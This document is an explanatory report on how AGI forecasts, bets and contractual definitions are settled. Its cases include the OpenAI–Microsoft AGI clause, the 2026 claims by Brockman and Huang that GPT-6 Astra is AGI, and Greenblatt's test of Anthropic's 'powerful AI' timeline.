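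*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad operational definition is worse than none, and compares it to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants to understand intelligence, but forecasters need a definition because without one nobody can show that they were wrong. When the definition is a list of criteria, they can reduce the harm by forecasting only whether those criteria will be met, and making a separate forecast for the broader idea of human-level AI.

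### Judges, lists and long bets

The simplest alternative to a list of tests is a named judge. Manifold's market on whether the Metaculus question is too weak will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI. This keeps the broad meaning of the term, but traders have to predict one person's opinion as well as the technology. The market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 relied on agreement among "industry experts". One bettor rejected this, arguing that such experts are biased.

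A varied list of tasks is harder for a specialised system to complete. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, made a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten varied tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it will, staking $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so on purely financial terms the bet is worth taking for him only if his chance of winning is above 91%.

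Seven of the tasks are things that many educated people or trained professionals can do:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- understand a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check

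The other three tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did everything except these three would score seven out of ten and lose the bet for Brundage, though hardly any human could do even one of them. This makes the list a demanding test of human-level AI. People could also argue for years about whether work is "worthy" of a prize it hasn't won.

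The best-known long bet has a more exact procedure. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each of three judges will interview a computer and three people online for two hours each, a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. If nobody organises the test before the deadline, Kapor will presumably win, however good the machines are.

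A market can avoid this problem by not requiring anyone to build or test the system. Its creator could promise to settle it at the probability the judge assigns to the claim that a few months' engineering would have been enough. If the judge is 70% confident, each "yes" share pays 70% of its full value. This criterion is similar to the definition of "feasible" in the AI Impacts surveys, and it suits capabilities that no company wants to develop. But the judge may be wrong about what engineers could have done, and no later event will correct the mistake.

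| Way of settling | What decides | What a "yes" would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by demonstration | Published results on four tests | Verified performance on those tests |
| Metaculus, by statement | The developer's credibility | Engineering readiness, on the developer's word |
| Named judge | One person's opinion | That the system fits the judge's idea of AGI |
| Expert panel | An agreed verdict | Verified performance only if the panel requires sound tests |
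| Marcus–Brundage bet | Eight of ten tasks | Verified performance, where people can agree on quality |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 24 hours of interviews | Verified ability to pass for a person in conversation |
| Judge's credence | An estimate of what engineers could have done | Engineering readiness, without verification |

None of these methods could show that a capability is impossible in principle, because a "no" covers only what happened before the deadline.

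### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the term was defined. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. According to documents reported by The Information in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

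A $100 billion earnings threshold is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure ability. A company could reach it with a very popular system that fell well short of human ability, and a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

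OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, so it made sense to have an independent panel that could stop either company from deciding alone. But the announcement named no members and described no test, so the panel would still have had to choose a standard of proof or get one from the contract.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, which apparently never had a declaration to examine. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both conclude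 that the change ended the AGI clause.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. About four months after the amendment, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI was created "about this time" and perhaps with "this model", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

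In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "blurry". He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". His claim was therefore a personal judgement about a gradual change. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results without using the term "AGI".

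Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put it more bluntly on 6 September, when he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to sell it many more chips.

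Huang had made a similar claim in March, months before Astra existed, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post gave no definition. A technology analyst told Roytburg that Astra could create such a company in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until someone did it with an AI model or an agent did it alone.

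Marcus had called Astra "pretty impressive" on launch day, but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He replied that Huang's post contained "no evidence and no definitions" and was an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly had one, which is a good reason to ask for better evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

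### What the proposed tests show

The AGI Society, which promotes research on general AI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

Proposed tests of human-level AI measure very different abilities. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from the system's design. The coffee test requires a robot to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the employment test measures whether a machine can do ordinary paid jobs. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a system would pass the others.

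The society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test. Astra had scores on many newer benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested it directly on several other proposed parts of general intelligence.

The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it, so the proof is better evidence about what OpenAI can build than about whether Astra is AGI.

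### The cases for and against

The strongest case for the claim relies on the older meaning of "general", which was "not limited to one task". Deep Blue could play only chess, while Astra can write software, solve research-level mathematics, operate a computer and learn unfamiliar games without instructions. On ARC-AGI-3 it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. No person is good at everything, so it would be unfair to require that of a machine. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* similarly argues that AGI exists at a low level, and that critics keep raising the standard towards superintelligence. The three prize-worthy tasks in the Marcus–Brundage list support that complaint.

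The case against calling Astra AGI is strongest under OpenAI's own definition, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, Astra's results on real projects matter more than its results on puzzles. Its success rate on the Remote Labor Index is about a fifth, far below the half that an equally good second freelancer might manage. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, says OpenAI's definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

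Other objections are weaker. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told the same publication he was very confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few odd failures matter only if the definition requires human ability at everything. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had to "babysit" GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but his experience with that system isn't evidence about Astra.

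Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the best evidence for Astra, largely agrees. It said it was not claiming AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet.

The claim is therefore defensible if AGI means one system with broad abilities, many of them at or above the level of an ordinary adult, but false on the available evidence if AGI means what OpenAI's charter describes. Huang didn't choose between these meanings, so his statement can't be judged. The two men's remarks wouldn't settle the Metaculus questions either, because a developer's statement counts only if it is about the listed criteria.

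Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates (rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year should push them close to 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra added little. Halperin also cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

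This is a useful check on predictions of explosive economic growth, because investors lose money if they are wrong. It is a poor test of whether AGI exists, since a very capable system might have little effect on growth for years if companies were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. Anthropic often calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a description that is hard to test.

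Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to make the forecast testable in late 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers from Anthropic's description that powerful AI could do three things:

- conduct AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do it now
- do virtually all the remote scientific research work of any one company or laboratory, in most fields
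- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The forecast would be clearly wrong if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of roughly 50%, because its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could".

The deadline hasn't passed, but Greenblatt worked out which milestones should be reached before then if the forecast were on track. He did this by compressing the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its original length. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones.

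| Date | Engineering tasks AI would complete more often than not | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Those that take a person a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Full automation |

Greenblatt suggests halving METR's 50% time horizon to compare it with this timeline, because real tasks inside a company are harder than benchmark tasks. In METR's November results, recent public models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. Halving that gives 20 hours, which is between the March and June milestones. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, public models would need another seven months to reach the timeline's two-week milestone for June 2026.

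As far as outsiders can tell, progress is therefore well behind Anthropic's forecast. METR's doubts about Claude Mythos 5.2 as an automated researcher support this conclusion. Full automation could still arrive quickly if AI sharply speeds up its own development, but progress would have to accelerate far beyond the recent trend within months.

But Greenblatt's own extrapolation has turned out too low. He expected METR's trend to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, and recent models have reached about 40. A forecaster could be right to reject Anthropic's date and still underestimate how fast AI is improving.

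If powerful AI does not arrive by July 2027, that will be only modest evidence for Greenblatt's forecast over Anthropic's. He gave this outcome a 94% chance and, on his reading, Anthropic gave it 50%, a ratio of less than two to one. If it does arrive by then, the ratio will be more than eight to one in Anthropic's favour. Greenblatt nevertheless wants those who made the forecast to admit it if they turn out to be wrong, and to change their views.

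Greenblatt expects employees of AI companies to be able to tell fairly easily whether AI can automate their own research, but outsiders may find out later if the companies don't release their strongest models.
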